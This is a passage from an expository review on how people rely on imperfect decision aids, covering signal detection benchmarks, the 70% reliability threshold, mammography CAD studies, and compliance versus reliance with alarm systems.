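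In one example, the user and the system each have a d′ of 1, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Without the system, the user should lean toward saying yes, so her best threshold is −0.69. With the system, her best threshold is −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 when there is no alarm.

Prevalence and the relative seriousness of the two errors determine the ratio the user requires without a system, but the factors by which she then multiplies it depend only on the system. At 1% prevalence, for instance, the required ratio without a system is 99 to 1 if both errors are equally serious. An alarm from the 90% system lowers it to 11 to 1, and silence raises it to 891 to 1. The ideal user would overrule most false alarms in this case, because a target is unlikely even after an alarm. In cancer screening, a miss is much more serious than a recall, which lowers all three ratios.

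Meyer and Kuchar also worked out that when users shift their thresholds too little, joint performance approaches what the user could achieve alone, and when they shift them too much, it approaches what the system could achieve alone. Over-reliance therefore does the most harm when the system is much worse than the user, and under-reliance when the system is much better. If the two are about equally good, shifting too far or not far enough does less harm, because neither performs much worse alone than the other.

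### How much a user and a system can achieve together

An alarm doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Mammogram software, for example, gives the same alarm whether its evidence is very strong or barely over the threshold. If the software showed the strength of its evidence instead, an ideal user could be more accurate.

Suppose she adds the system's evidence to her own, giving each a weight. The best weights are proportional to each one's d′, so that the better judge counts for more. If the two sets of errors are independent, the result is:

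d′ team = √(d′ user² + d′ system²)

Bartlett and McCarley credit this *optimal weighting* model to Sorkin and Dai (1994) and later work by Sorkin and colleagues. It treats an aided decision as a joint decision by two judges, each with a separate estimate. For the user in the example and the 90% system, whose d′ is 2.563, the formula gives a combined d′ of √(2.83 + 6.57), or 3.07. That corresponds to 93.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% when the ideal user sees only alarms.

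The exact weights matter little when the system is any good. If the user weighted the two sources equally, the team's d′ would be the sum of their d′ values divided by √2, or 3.00, and her accuracy would be 93.3%. But if the system were worthless, equal weighting would lower her accuracy from 80% to about 72%, because half of what she combined would be noise.

For alarms there is no equally simple formula. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best joint performance for many combinations of user and system, and found that a small correction fits the results closely:

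d′ team ≈ √(d′ user² + d′ system² − 0.3 × d′ user × d′ system)

This assumes that the designer has also chosen the system's threshold to get the most out of the pair. Even then, the pair does only modestly better than its more accurate member would alone, and the gain is largest when the two have similar ability. If the user and the system each have a d′ of 1, their best joint d′ is about 1.3. If the system's d′ is only 0.5, the best joint d′ is about 1.08. If the system's d′ is 2, the best joint d′ is about 2.06, so the user adds almost nothing.

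Many current AI systems give a confidence score with each answer, and *Beyond Accuracy* derives a benchmark for this kind of advice. In the simplest version, the user is equally confident on every case and accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence exceeds the *switch point*, the confidence at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as she is. Her accuracy then depends on her own ability, the AI's accuracy, and how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

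A user who is right 70% of the time alone could get advice from either of two AIs. The first is 75% accurate, but its confidence scores only 0.6 for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, where chance is 0.5. The second is only 66% accurate but scores 0.9. According to the formula in *Beyond Accuracy*, an ideal user would reach 76% accuracy with the first AI and 82% with the second. Even ideal users may therefore not become more accurate when a system's accuracy improves, if its confidence becomes a worse guide to when it is right.

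### When the user and the system make the same mistakes

All of these benchmarks assume that the user's errors and the system's errors are independent. But a faint tumour is hard to spot for both a radiologist and the software, and software trained on radiologists' decisions may learn some of their mistakes. The system can then improve the user's accuracy less, because it tends to fail where the user most needs help.

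The loss is easy to calculate for a user and a system with the same d′ that share graded evidence. If r is the correlation between their evidence among targets, and likewise among non-targets, then:

d′ team = d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

If the user and the system are each 80% accurate alone, together they can reach 88% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0, and 83% when r is 0.5. When r is 1 they stay at 80%, because the system adds no information the user doesn't already have. A researcher who uses the benchmark for independent errors when the errors are correlated will underestimate how well users used the system.

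Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reach a similar conclusion without bell curves. They consider an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. She accepts 70% of the aid's correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, and works out her own answer when she rejects it. If she is right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, whether or not the advice was correct, her overall accuracy is 74%. But if she can solve only problems that the aid also solves, her own answer is always wrong when she rejects wrong advice, and her overall accuracy falls to 67%, below the 70% she would get by accepting all the advice.

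If the user loses no time considering advice, such overlap lowers her accuracy by about seven points compared with the independent case. Lehner and colleagues call the effect small, but they counted lost time only in the independent case, where the user was right 40% of the time after rejecting advice. In the overlapping case, they let her solve 60% of all problems, as she would alone.

They mainly argue that considering fallible advice can be worse than either accepting or ignoring all of it. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time. If the user accepts half of its advice at random and is right only 40% of the time on the rest, her accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 55%, which is lower than either she or the aid would score alone. They think it reasonable to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users cannot tell good advice from bad, because telling them apart would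 require the weaker problem-solver to judge the stronger one before solving the problem herself.

Lehner's assumption is too pessimistic for tasks like reading mammograms, where the user can look at the case while considering the advice. The ideal user in the earlier example agrees with 98% of correct alarms and 68% of false ones, using only her own view of the image and no special knowledge of when the system fails. The assumption suits problems that take a long time to solve, where the user has to decide whether to trust a recommendation before she has her own answer to compare it with.

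### How people compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to these benchmarks. They recruited 113 people at an Australian university for three experiments and asked them to judge whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. On average, 52% of the dots were the dominant colour. After practising both ways, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and learned after every image whether their own answer was correct.

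The researchers generated the aid's advice from a statistical model instead of analysing the images, so its errors were unrelated to which images people found hard. The independent benchmark is therefore fair here, but the aid is less like most real systems. The aid gave its advice as a colour, along with a number for the strength of its evidence in the first and third experiments but not the second. The third experiment also gave participants points for correct answers.

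The aid helped in all three experiments. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by always copying its answers.

To work out what people were doing, Bartlett and McCarley compared the observed d′ with the d′ predicted by each of seven strategies. The last column of the table gives predicted d′ minus observed d′ across all three experiments, so a positive number means people did worse than the strategy would have.

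| Strategy | How it settles the answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the two sources of graded evidence, weighted by ability | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds them with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Ideal threshold shift | Moves the user's threshold by the best amount after each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| No/no | Says no only if both the user and the aid say no | 0.46 |
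| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is better | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Settles disagreements in the aid's favour 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Participants' d′ rose by 0.54 with the aid. It would have risen by 1.23 if they had shifted their thresholds ideally, so they got less than half of the available benefit. They also seem to have ignored the numbers showing how strong the aid's evidence was, since they improved no more when they saw those numbers than when they didn't.

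The closest match was probability matching, but participants were probably not doing that, because someone who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements has a much stronger tendency to agree with it than they had. Bartlett and McCarley then fitted more flexible versions of the models, and two did about equally well. In one, each person sided with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, which could be anywhere from none to all, with no typical value. In the other, people moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, to −0.54 and 0.60 on average when the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley lean toward the second, partly because it gives a consistent account of how people behave. It also fits a long series of experiments, summarised by Meyer and Kuchar, in which people adjusted their thresholds too little in response to prevalence and payoffs, a tendency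 known as *sluggish beta*.

A later experiment could distinguish the two accounts. If people shift their thresholds, they should overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. Their confidence should not affect how often they overrule it if they side with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements.

People who shift their thresholds too little do relatively well with poor systems. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not, yet people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid and fell well short of it with the others. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, explains that the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who tend to ignore aids look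 efficient. Even the ideal user gains less than a point from a 60% system, as the earlier table shows.

*Leaving money on the table* found the same pattern with 127 participants and also varied task difficulty. Each person worked with one level of aid reliability and one level of difficulty. They always did worse than the ideal, and the shortfall was greatest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they had most to gain from depending on the aid. The paper attributes this to people not increasing their dependence enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder. A shallow accuracy slope can therefore indicate under-reliance on the better system as well as healthy independence from the worse one.

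### Doing worse than the alarm system, and worse than alone

In the experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, the aid was better than most of its users. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) also tested a system that was worse than its users. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, deciding from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. Everyone worked alone first and then with a system that was either 90% or 70% accurate. In both stages, half of the students were told after each decision whether they had been right.

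The table gives the d′ values. The last column is the result of applying the ideal threshold rule to the students' unaided d′, assuming independent errors.

| System | System alone | Students alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 2.60 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2.8 |
| 70% accurate | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 2.0 |

With the better system, the students did worse than the system alone, even with feedback, and without feedback they did not do significantly better than on their own. With the weaker system, they did significantly worse than on their own, and feedback made no difference. Judged by performance, the same kind of student under-relied on the better system and over-relied on the weaker one, like the user in the earlier example whose behaviour stayed the same.

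Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored the weaker system because it could not improve their performance. By the ideal-user calculation, however, a 70% system with independent errors could have helped slightly, raising their d′ from 1.79 to about 2.0. The students would still have performed better by ignoring the system than they actually did.

It is less clear that the students did worse because they gave the weaker system too much weight. Under the ideal rule, the thresholds after an alarm and after silence differ by about 0.95. The students' average gap was about 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it, both fairly close to ideal. If they had examined the bars as well as they did when working alone, these gaps should have given them a d′ of nearly 2.0. With the better system and no feedback, the same calculation predicts a d′ of about 2.7, but they achieved 2.0.

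Something else must have lowered their performance. They may have looked less carefully once a system was helping them. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a faint sound with the help of a light. When the light was highly informative, they appeared to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound alone was still the better guide. Some students may also have relied on the system far too much while others hardly used it, which an average would not show. Or the students may have been tired, since the aided decisions always came last, after 60 practice decisions and 60 test decisions alone and another 80 practice decisions with the system. A group that made the last 200 decisions without a system would have shown how much of the loss was due to fatigue.

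Wiczorek and Meyer's results did not support their hypothesis that people rely on a system when they trust it more than themselves. Students who trusted the system more after training relied on it somewhat more when it gave no alarm, but their confidence in their own ability predicted neither their reliance nor their performance. The researchers suggest that the students saw themselves and the system as a team in which both members ought to contribute. Someone who thought this way would let a poor system influence some decisions out of fairness, and would keep overruling a good one to do her share.

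## Does user accuracy fall when system accuracy falls?

In most experiments that vary a system's accuracy, user accuracy falls when system accuracy falls. The size of the drop varies widely, and in a few studies a poor system did not measurably reduce user accuracy. How much user accuracy falls for a given fall in system accuracy reflects how much the system influences users, so it is more informative than whether user accuracy falls at all.

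### Mammograms with good marks, bad marks and no marks

The most direct test in medicine is *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001). Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a screen, of which 85 were positive and 35 were negative. The cases contained 209 digitized mammograms, which showed 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer.

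The radiologists read the cases in five display modes. One had no marks. The other four combined a sensitivity of 90% or 50% (the share of abnormalities marked) with 0.5 or 2.0 false marks per image. The table shows roughly what this meant for a radiologist reading the whole set, counting each abnormality once.

| Abnormalities marked | False marks per image | Abnormalities left unmarked | False marks in the set | Share of marks that were right |
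|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 | 105 | 45% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 10 | 420 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 48 | 105 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 48 | 420 | 10% |

Even the best software gave more false marks than true ones. With the worst, nine in ten marks were false and half of the abnormalities were unmarked.

Zheng's group scored the radiologists with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which, like d′, measures how well a reader separates positive from negative cases regardless of threshold. The radiologists performed significantly better with the best software's marks than with no marks, and their performance declined significantly as the marks became less accurate (p < 0.01 for both). All seven radiologists showed the same trends, which is reassuring in such a small sample.

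False marks had more effect on the detection of masses, while the software's sensitivity had more effect on the detection of microcalcifications. One plausible reason is that a mass can look much like normal dense tissue, so it is hard to judge whether a marked patch is real, while specks of calcium are easy to overlook, so a mark helps mainly by drawing attention to them.

Poorer marks also increased the rate at which radiologists missed abnormalities in unmarked areas. This rate is more informative than the number of misses, which would rise even if the radiologists ignored the software, because the less sensitive version leaves 48 abnormalities unmarked instead of 10. Extra false marks do not change which abnormalities go unmarked, so if they raised the miss rate, the radiologists must have read the rest of the image differently. Perhaps they focused on the marks and searched less carefully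 elsewhere.

Every radiologist read the same cases in every mode, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain these results, although some radiologists may have remembered cases from earlier readings. Also, 71% of the cases were positive, far more than in ordinary screening. The experiment is good evidence that less accurate software reduced these radiologists' accuracy, but it does not show that they over-relied on it, since even an ideal user loses accuracy when the advice contains less information.

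A follow-up study by Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, focused on masses and examined classification as well as detection under different marking conditions. The marks show a radiologist where to look, so they could help her find a mass without helping her decide whether it is malignant. A drop in the quality of the marks might then affect detection much more than classification.

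### The studies behind the review's correlation

Goddard's review treats a correlation between system accuracy and user accuracy as one sign of automation bias. For this correlation, it cites Workman (2005), Ikeda, Ishigaki and Yamauchi (2000), and Li and colleagues (2006). It lists Zheng's experiment separately, with three other CAD studies in which inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity and specificity.

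Workman studied the use, disuse and misuse of an expert decision support system. He drew on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains what people do by their attitudes, the social pressure on them and how much control they think they have. Later research cites the study for a link between misusing such a system and making wrong decisions. That link could hold even if the system's accuracy never changed.

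Ikeda and his co-authors ran a signal detection experiment on how CAD affects radiologists' performance, which is much closer to what Zheng's group did. A radiologist can see a nodule clearly and still recommend the wrong next step. Li's group studied the recommendation stage, which comes later, and tested whether computer-aided diagnosis improved radiologists' recommendations for managing small nodules found on CT scans.

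The three studies concern three different things: misuse of an expert system, diagnostic performance and treatment recommendations. They may all be consistent with the idea that bad systems lead to bad decisions, but nobody could average them into one estimate of how much user accuracy falls as system accuracy falls. This is another reason to agree with Goddard that the measure is indirect.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

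Human-factors researchers claim, more specifically, that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at it and then try to improve on it. Rein's team was working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more controllers.

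Wickens and Dixon included a study only if it met four conditions:

- Users could see all the raw information that the aid used.
- The experiment had a condition without the aid and at least one with an imperfect aid.
- The report gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, meaning the share of events it got right.
- Users had experienced the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

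Sixteen studies qualified, providing 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. In a few studies with several reliability levels, they gave a condition +2 or −2 if it was significantly more extreme than another that already differed from the baseline. They then fitted a straight line to predict the scores from reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

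The scoring discards a lot of information. A large benefit in a small experiment can fall short of significance and score 0, while a trivial benefit in a huge one scores +1. Rein and colleagues replaced the scores with Cohen's d, the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. As a rough guide, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. They also dropped studies without a usable baseline or enough detail and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was:

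effect of the aid (in d) = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The zero crossing is at 0.65, close to the original figure, but the uncertainty is much larger. Resampling the 34 comparisons a million times gave a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.72 for the crossing point. At the lower end, an aid in a two-choice task would be wrong more often than right. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because the resampling treated the comparisons as independent when many came from the same experiments.

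Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the effect. Two comparisons from a single visual search experiment strongly influenced the line, and removing them moved the crossing point to 0.62. More worryingly, all nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, on very similar flying tasks. Without those two studies there would be no crossing point to estimate. In the remaining data, the aid helped or made no difference, at reliabilities as low as 67%.

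The upward trend is better supported than the crossing point. Six of the 12 studies tested aids at two levels of reliability, so the two levels can be compared within each study. The table gives the average effect at each level, calculated from the individual effects that Rein's team list.

| Task | Less reliable aid | Effect | More reliable aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating drones | 64% | −0.6 | 80% | −0.2 |
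| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Driving | 71% | 1.1 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Identifying friend or foe | 75% | 0.8 | 88% | 1.6 |
| Visual search | 75% | 1.4 | 95% | 6.1 |
| Artificial detection task | 95% | 0.5 | 98% | 0.8 |

In all six, people gained more, or lost less, with the more reliable aid. But the break-even point clearly differs between tasks. An 80% reliable aid slightly harmed drone operators' performance, while a 75% reliable one helped a lot in visual search. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some of these effects are for response time instead of accuracy, and the drone operators were doing other tasks at the same time.

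The reliability percentages aren't strictly comparable either. In the artificial detection task, the aid with 95% reliability detected only 40% of the targets, and only 40% of its alarms were correct. It scored so well because targets were rare. Rein's team had this problem with their conflict-warning tool. Its reliability was well above their estimated range for the break-even point when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, and below that range when they counted none. They looked for a break-even point based on the aid's hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of its alarms that were correct, but none of these was dependably related to performance.

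Other researchers often cite the 70% figure with less caution. For example, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a "critical threshold" of 70–75%, below which automation may make performance worse than having none. It would be more accurate to say that aids tend to help more as they become more reliable, and that the data show only roughly where they begin to help.

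### Why the break-even point depends on the user

Even with perfect data, a single break-even point would be surprising, because users differ in how well they do alone. Suppose a user sides with the system in a fixed share of their disagreements, whether or not the system is right. Siding with it gains her a correct answer when it is right and she is wrong, and loses her one when it is wrong and she is right. The difference in frequency between those two kinds of case is simply the difference between the two accuracies, so:

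accuracy with the system = u + k × (s − u)

where u is her accuracy alone, s is the system's accuracy and k is the share of disagreements in which she sides with it. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Her accuracy slope is k, and she breaks even when the system is exactly as accurate as she is, whatever the value of k.

The table applies the formula to three users who side with the system in half of all disagreements.

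| User alone | With a 60% system | With a 70% system | With an 80% system | With a 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

A system that is 70% accurate raises the weakest user's accuracy and lowers that of the other two. The strongest user loses accuracy even with a 90% accurate system, which is well above the range where the usual rule of thumb predicts harm. All three users treat the system in the same way, and the slope of user accuracy against system accuracy is the same for each.

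A user who can tell good advice from bad can benefit from a system less accurate than she is. The user with fixed thresholds in the previous section was right 80% of the time alone, but she broke even with a system that was about 61% accurate because she tended to overrule it when her own evidence was strong. Users who are distracted or slowed down by the system may need one considerably more accurate than they are. A user's accuracy alone is therefore a first estimate of how accurate a system must be to help, and the required accuracy is lower for users who judge the advice well.

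According to the summary of earlier results in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, automation improves performance when it is more reliable than the person alone, though by less than complete dependence on it would. People depend on automation less as its reliability drops, but some continue to depend on it below a reliability of about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it.

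That pattern fits people who adjust in the right direction but not far enough. It also means the formula's k is unlikely to stay constant over a wide range of accuracy. If people side with a good system in 60% of disagreements and a poor one in 30%, the line becomes a curve, and the slope between two points depends on which two systems the researcher chose.

### Systems that were poor but did little harm

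Some studies found that a system didn't mislead users even where it easily could have. Goddard cites Moberg (2001), who tested CAD on interval breast cancers, which are found between screenings. CAD raised specificity and had no effect on sensitivity, even though false marks should, if anything, lower specificity. Moberg's main explanation was that the software's false marks generally fell on different features from those people mistake for cancer, so the radiologists could dismiss them fairly easily.

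The equations in the previous section show that a system's specificity affects the user's only if false alarms change how often she says yes. Suppose a radiologist recalls 10% of healthy women when the software is silent. If she can recognize nearly every false mark as an error, she will also recall about 10% of the healthy women whose images have marks. Her specificity is then about 90% whether the software falsely marks a fifth of healthy women or three-fifths.

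The same software could still have a steep slope for sensitivity, because a radiologist may easily reject a mark on something harmless but still miss an unmarked cancer. A different product with the same specificity might put its false marks on shadows that radiologists find suspicious, which could greatly lower the radiologists' specificity. Two systems with identical error rates can therefore produce different slopes in the same users.

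Goddard also attributes the lack of harm to checking, because pilots responded to an alert by looking more closely at the raw data. This finding probably comes from Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007), who studied alerts for conflicts between aircraft and whom she cites alongside Moberg. Checking takes time, but it means that a false alert need not cause an error. Goddard mentions a more striking case, in which users of an assistant for identifying antibodies in blood improved even when its advice was inappropriate.

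A meta-analysis in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) found that people checked an aid's advice more when the aid performed worse. It separated people who followed an aid blindly from people who first checked its advice against other information. The more often an aid's alarms were correct, the more often people acted on them without checking, with a regression coefficient of 0.74. Likewise, the more often an aid's silence was correct, the more often people relied on it without checking, with a coefficient of 0.89.

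Checking of this kind flattens the accuracy slope, because users who correct many of a poor system's errors lose less accuracy than the system does. The checking takes time and effort, which a study that records only accuracy won't measure. Users can also make the opposite trade. In Schuler's own experiments, people looked for threats in images while keeping a moving target under control, and they accepted lower accuracy in detecting threats so that they could give more attention to the target. A researcher who looked only at threat detection might call this over-reliance, but the participants did it deliberately to improve their overall performance.

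### Recent experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the same people with a good aid, a useless aid and no aid. Thirty-six students in Taiwan had two seconds to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Half of the shapes were easy and half were difficult. In one session, an on-screen avatar gave advice that was right 82% of the time. In another, a different avatar was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The third session had no advice. Each session had 400 trials with feedback after every answer, so the students had many chances to learn which avatar's advice was worth following.

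On difficult shapes, users were about two percentage points more accurate with the good aid than with the useless one (95% confidence interval from almost zero to three points). The aids' own accuracy differed by 32 points, so the accuracy slope, the change in user accuracy per point of aid accuracy, was only about 0.06. On easy shapes there was no meaningful difference. Compared with no advice, the good aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by about one point, which could have been chance.

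A slope this shallow might mean that the students sensibly ignored the coin-flip aid, but if so, they also got very little out of the good one. The slope may also understate how much people relied on the aids, because Zhang's team excluded four of the 36 students before the analysis. On difficult shapes where the good aid gave wrong advice, these four had been right less than half the time, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't engaging with the task. But someone who copied the aid would show the same pattern and have a slope of 1. If all four had copied both aids throughout, including them would have raised the average slope from about 0.06 to about 0.17. Excluding inattentive participants is reasonable in a study of decision efficiency, but in a study of reliance it can remove the people who relied on the aids most.

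When the researchers gave equal weight to trials with right advice and trials with wrong advice, people were more accurate with the useless aid than with the good one, because the good aid's errors misled them more. But the good aid was wrong on only 18% of trials, so when right and wrong advice were weighted by how often each occurred, people were slightly more accurate with the good aid on difficult shapes.

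In a second experiment, another 36 students saw the same kinds of advice, but the two aids and the unaided trials now came in random order. The good aid improved accuracy on difficult shapes compared with both the useless aid (d = 0.80) and no aid (d = 0.63). Accuracy with the useless aid did not differ significantly from accuracy with no aid. Once the researchers accounted for whether the advice on each trial was right, they no longer found a significant effect of which aid had given it.

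This is close to what the theory predicts for a user whose behaviour stays the same. The students seem to have treated the two avatars much alike, perhaps because keeping track of them from one trial to the next was too hard. They were still more accurate with the good aid, because more of its advice was right. In both experiments, people also took longer to answer with the useless aid than with no aid, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show.

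Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, studied people who decide whether two photographs show the same face, as a passport officer does. In their first analysis, 101 people did the task alone and then with a simulated face recognition system that was right 97.6% of the time. The participants' average accuracy rose from 75.8% alone to 85.0% with the system, but they would have scored 97.6% if they had always copied its answer.

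By the formula above, this is what would have happened if they had sided with the system in about 42% of disagreements, regardless of who was right. Their accuracy would not necessarily fall by 0.42 points for every point the system lost, since people might well rely less on a system that made more mistakes. Carragher and colleagues could not test this because they used only one level of system accuracy in each experiment. The system also made only two errors in 84 trials, so people had very little opportunity to learn when it went wrong.

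People differed widely in how much they improved. Those who said afterwards that they would prefer to work with the computer again had gained 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 for those who would have preferred a human partner. The researchers asked only after the task, so some people may have liked the system because it had helped them. In a second experiment, with 160 participants and a 95% accurate system, they measured trust before the task as well as after. People who trusted automation more relative to themselves again improved more. On average, both those who trusted the system and those who didn't were still less accurate than the system alone, although a few people reached 100% with its help.

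These people, like those in *Leaving money on the table*, would have done better if they had relied on the system more. If the researchers had made the system slightly worse and users' accuracy had dropped, the usual interpretation would have been that users relied on the system too much, even though they were already relying on it too little.

Newer work also examines whether users notice a drop in system accuracy. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* re-analyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid that became less reliable by varying amounts. For each period of monitoring, it estimates how much reliability the aid had to lose before people had a 50% chance of reporting a failure. This measures detection rather than inspection accuracy, but the two are related. If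 a drop is too small to notice, people will keep using the aid as they did before, and their accuracy will fall at a rate that depends on those habits.

Noticing that a system has become less accurate may not be enough to keep user accuracy from falling, because a person can notice this and still be unable to tell which of the system's answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pop and colleagues in which people doing a simulated X-ray task revised their estimates of an aid's reliability when it changed, especially if they had expected a lot of the aid. But Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that people whose trust and estimates tracked changes in an aid's reliability performed better or were better at spotting its failures.

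## Do a system's misses and false alarms affect users differently?

Users who know that a system has become less accurate are better prepared if they also know which kind of error has become more common. Omission errors, in which users miss what the system missed, lower their sensitivity, and commission errors, in which they accept a false alarm, lower their specificity. But after enough false alarms, users may start to dismiss true alarms too, which also lowers their sensitivity (the *cry-wolf effect*). Sensitivity can therefore fall because the system misses too much or because it gives too many false alarms, and a single figure for system accuracy does not show which.

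The review by Goddard and colleagues pairs commission errors with sensitivity and omission errors with specificity. That pairing is backwards for software that only marks suspicious areas, but it makes more sense for a system that also reports negative findings. If an AI wrongly labels a tumour "benign" and the radiologist agrees, she commits a commission error by following incorrect advice, and her sensitivity falls. Researchers who report sensitivity and specificity for each type of system output avoid this ambiguity.

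### Responses to alarms and responses to silence

The distinction between compliance and reliance, which appeared earlier in the study of baggage screeners, comes from Joachim Meyer. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to act when there is an alert, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as there is none. The term *narrow reliance* will refer to this second tendency, to distinguish it from reliance in general.

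How much a user should trust an alarm depends on the share of alarms that are correct, and how much to trust silence depends on the share of silences that are correct. If an engine monitor gives many false alarms but never misses a fault, a sensible pilot would check the gauges after every alarm but not during silence. If the monitor instead misses many faults but never gives a false alarm, she would act on alarms at once and check the gauges during silence.

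Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened on half of the trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. The errors were all false alarms for one of these aids and all misses for the other. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had been right.

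The table shows the results for the three groups with aids. The students' sensitivity and specificity follow from the rates at which they agreed with each type of output.

| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that set off the alarm | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Normal trials with a false alarm | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Students' sensitivity | 96% | 93% | 96% |
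| Students' specificity | 93% | 70% | 82% |
| Students' d′ | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The miss-prone aid missed four failures in five, yet it hardly affected the students' sensitivity, because they caught 95% of the failures it missed. However, they read the difficult gauge themselves and sometimes misread it, so they reported more failures that had not happened. Their tracking also got worse. A system's misses lead directly to user misses when users assume that no alert means no failure, and these students had good reason not to assume that.

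The two imperfect aids were equally accurate, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse, on both d′ and speed, than students with the miss-prone one. They also did worse than students with no aid, whose d′ was 3.03. They accepted about a third of the false alarms. They responded to nearly all the true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for students with the miss-prone aid.

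Compliance and narrow reliance were only partly separate. Misses lowered only narrow reliance, as the theory predicts, but false alarms lowered both. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so the students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But even then they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

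Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A user notices a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms may do more to convince her that the whole system is unreliable. She may also watch the gauge in advance so she can judge the next alarm quickly, or the frequent sounds may distract her.

The groups were small, with eight students each and one later excluded, but the result fits earlier work by the same laboratory. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots flying a simulated drone with similar aids. According to Dixon, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention toward the raw data and away from their other tasks, although the study had too little statistical power for a firm conclusion.

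Later results make it doubtful that false alarms are worse in general. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a simulated baggage-screening task and a points system that encouraged people to lean toward "yes", toward "no" or neither way. People responded faster to targets with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one. But Bartlett and McCarley found no general difference between the effects of the two kinds of error on response time or accuracy. Part of the harm in Dixon's experiment was to the tracking task, and accuracy at screening bags would not measure that kind of harm.

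Driving research is also inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that people ignored warnings at both levels of reliability it tested. Some of the simulator studies it cites found that drivers complied less when false alarms were more common, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one of the simulator studies, drivers who had learned to ignore the system because of its false alarms (the cry-wolf effect) were less affected when it missed a critical event, which protected them from omission errors.

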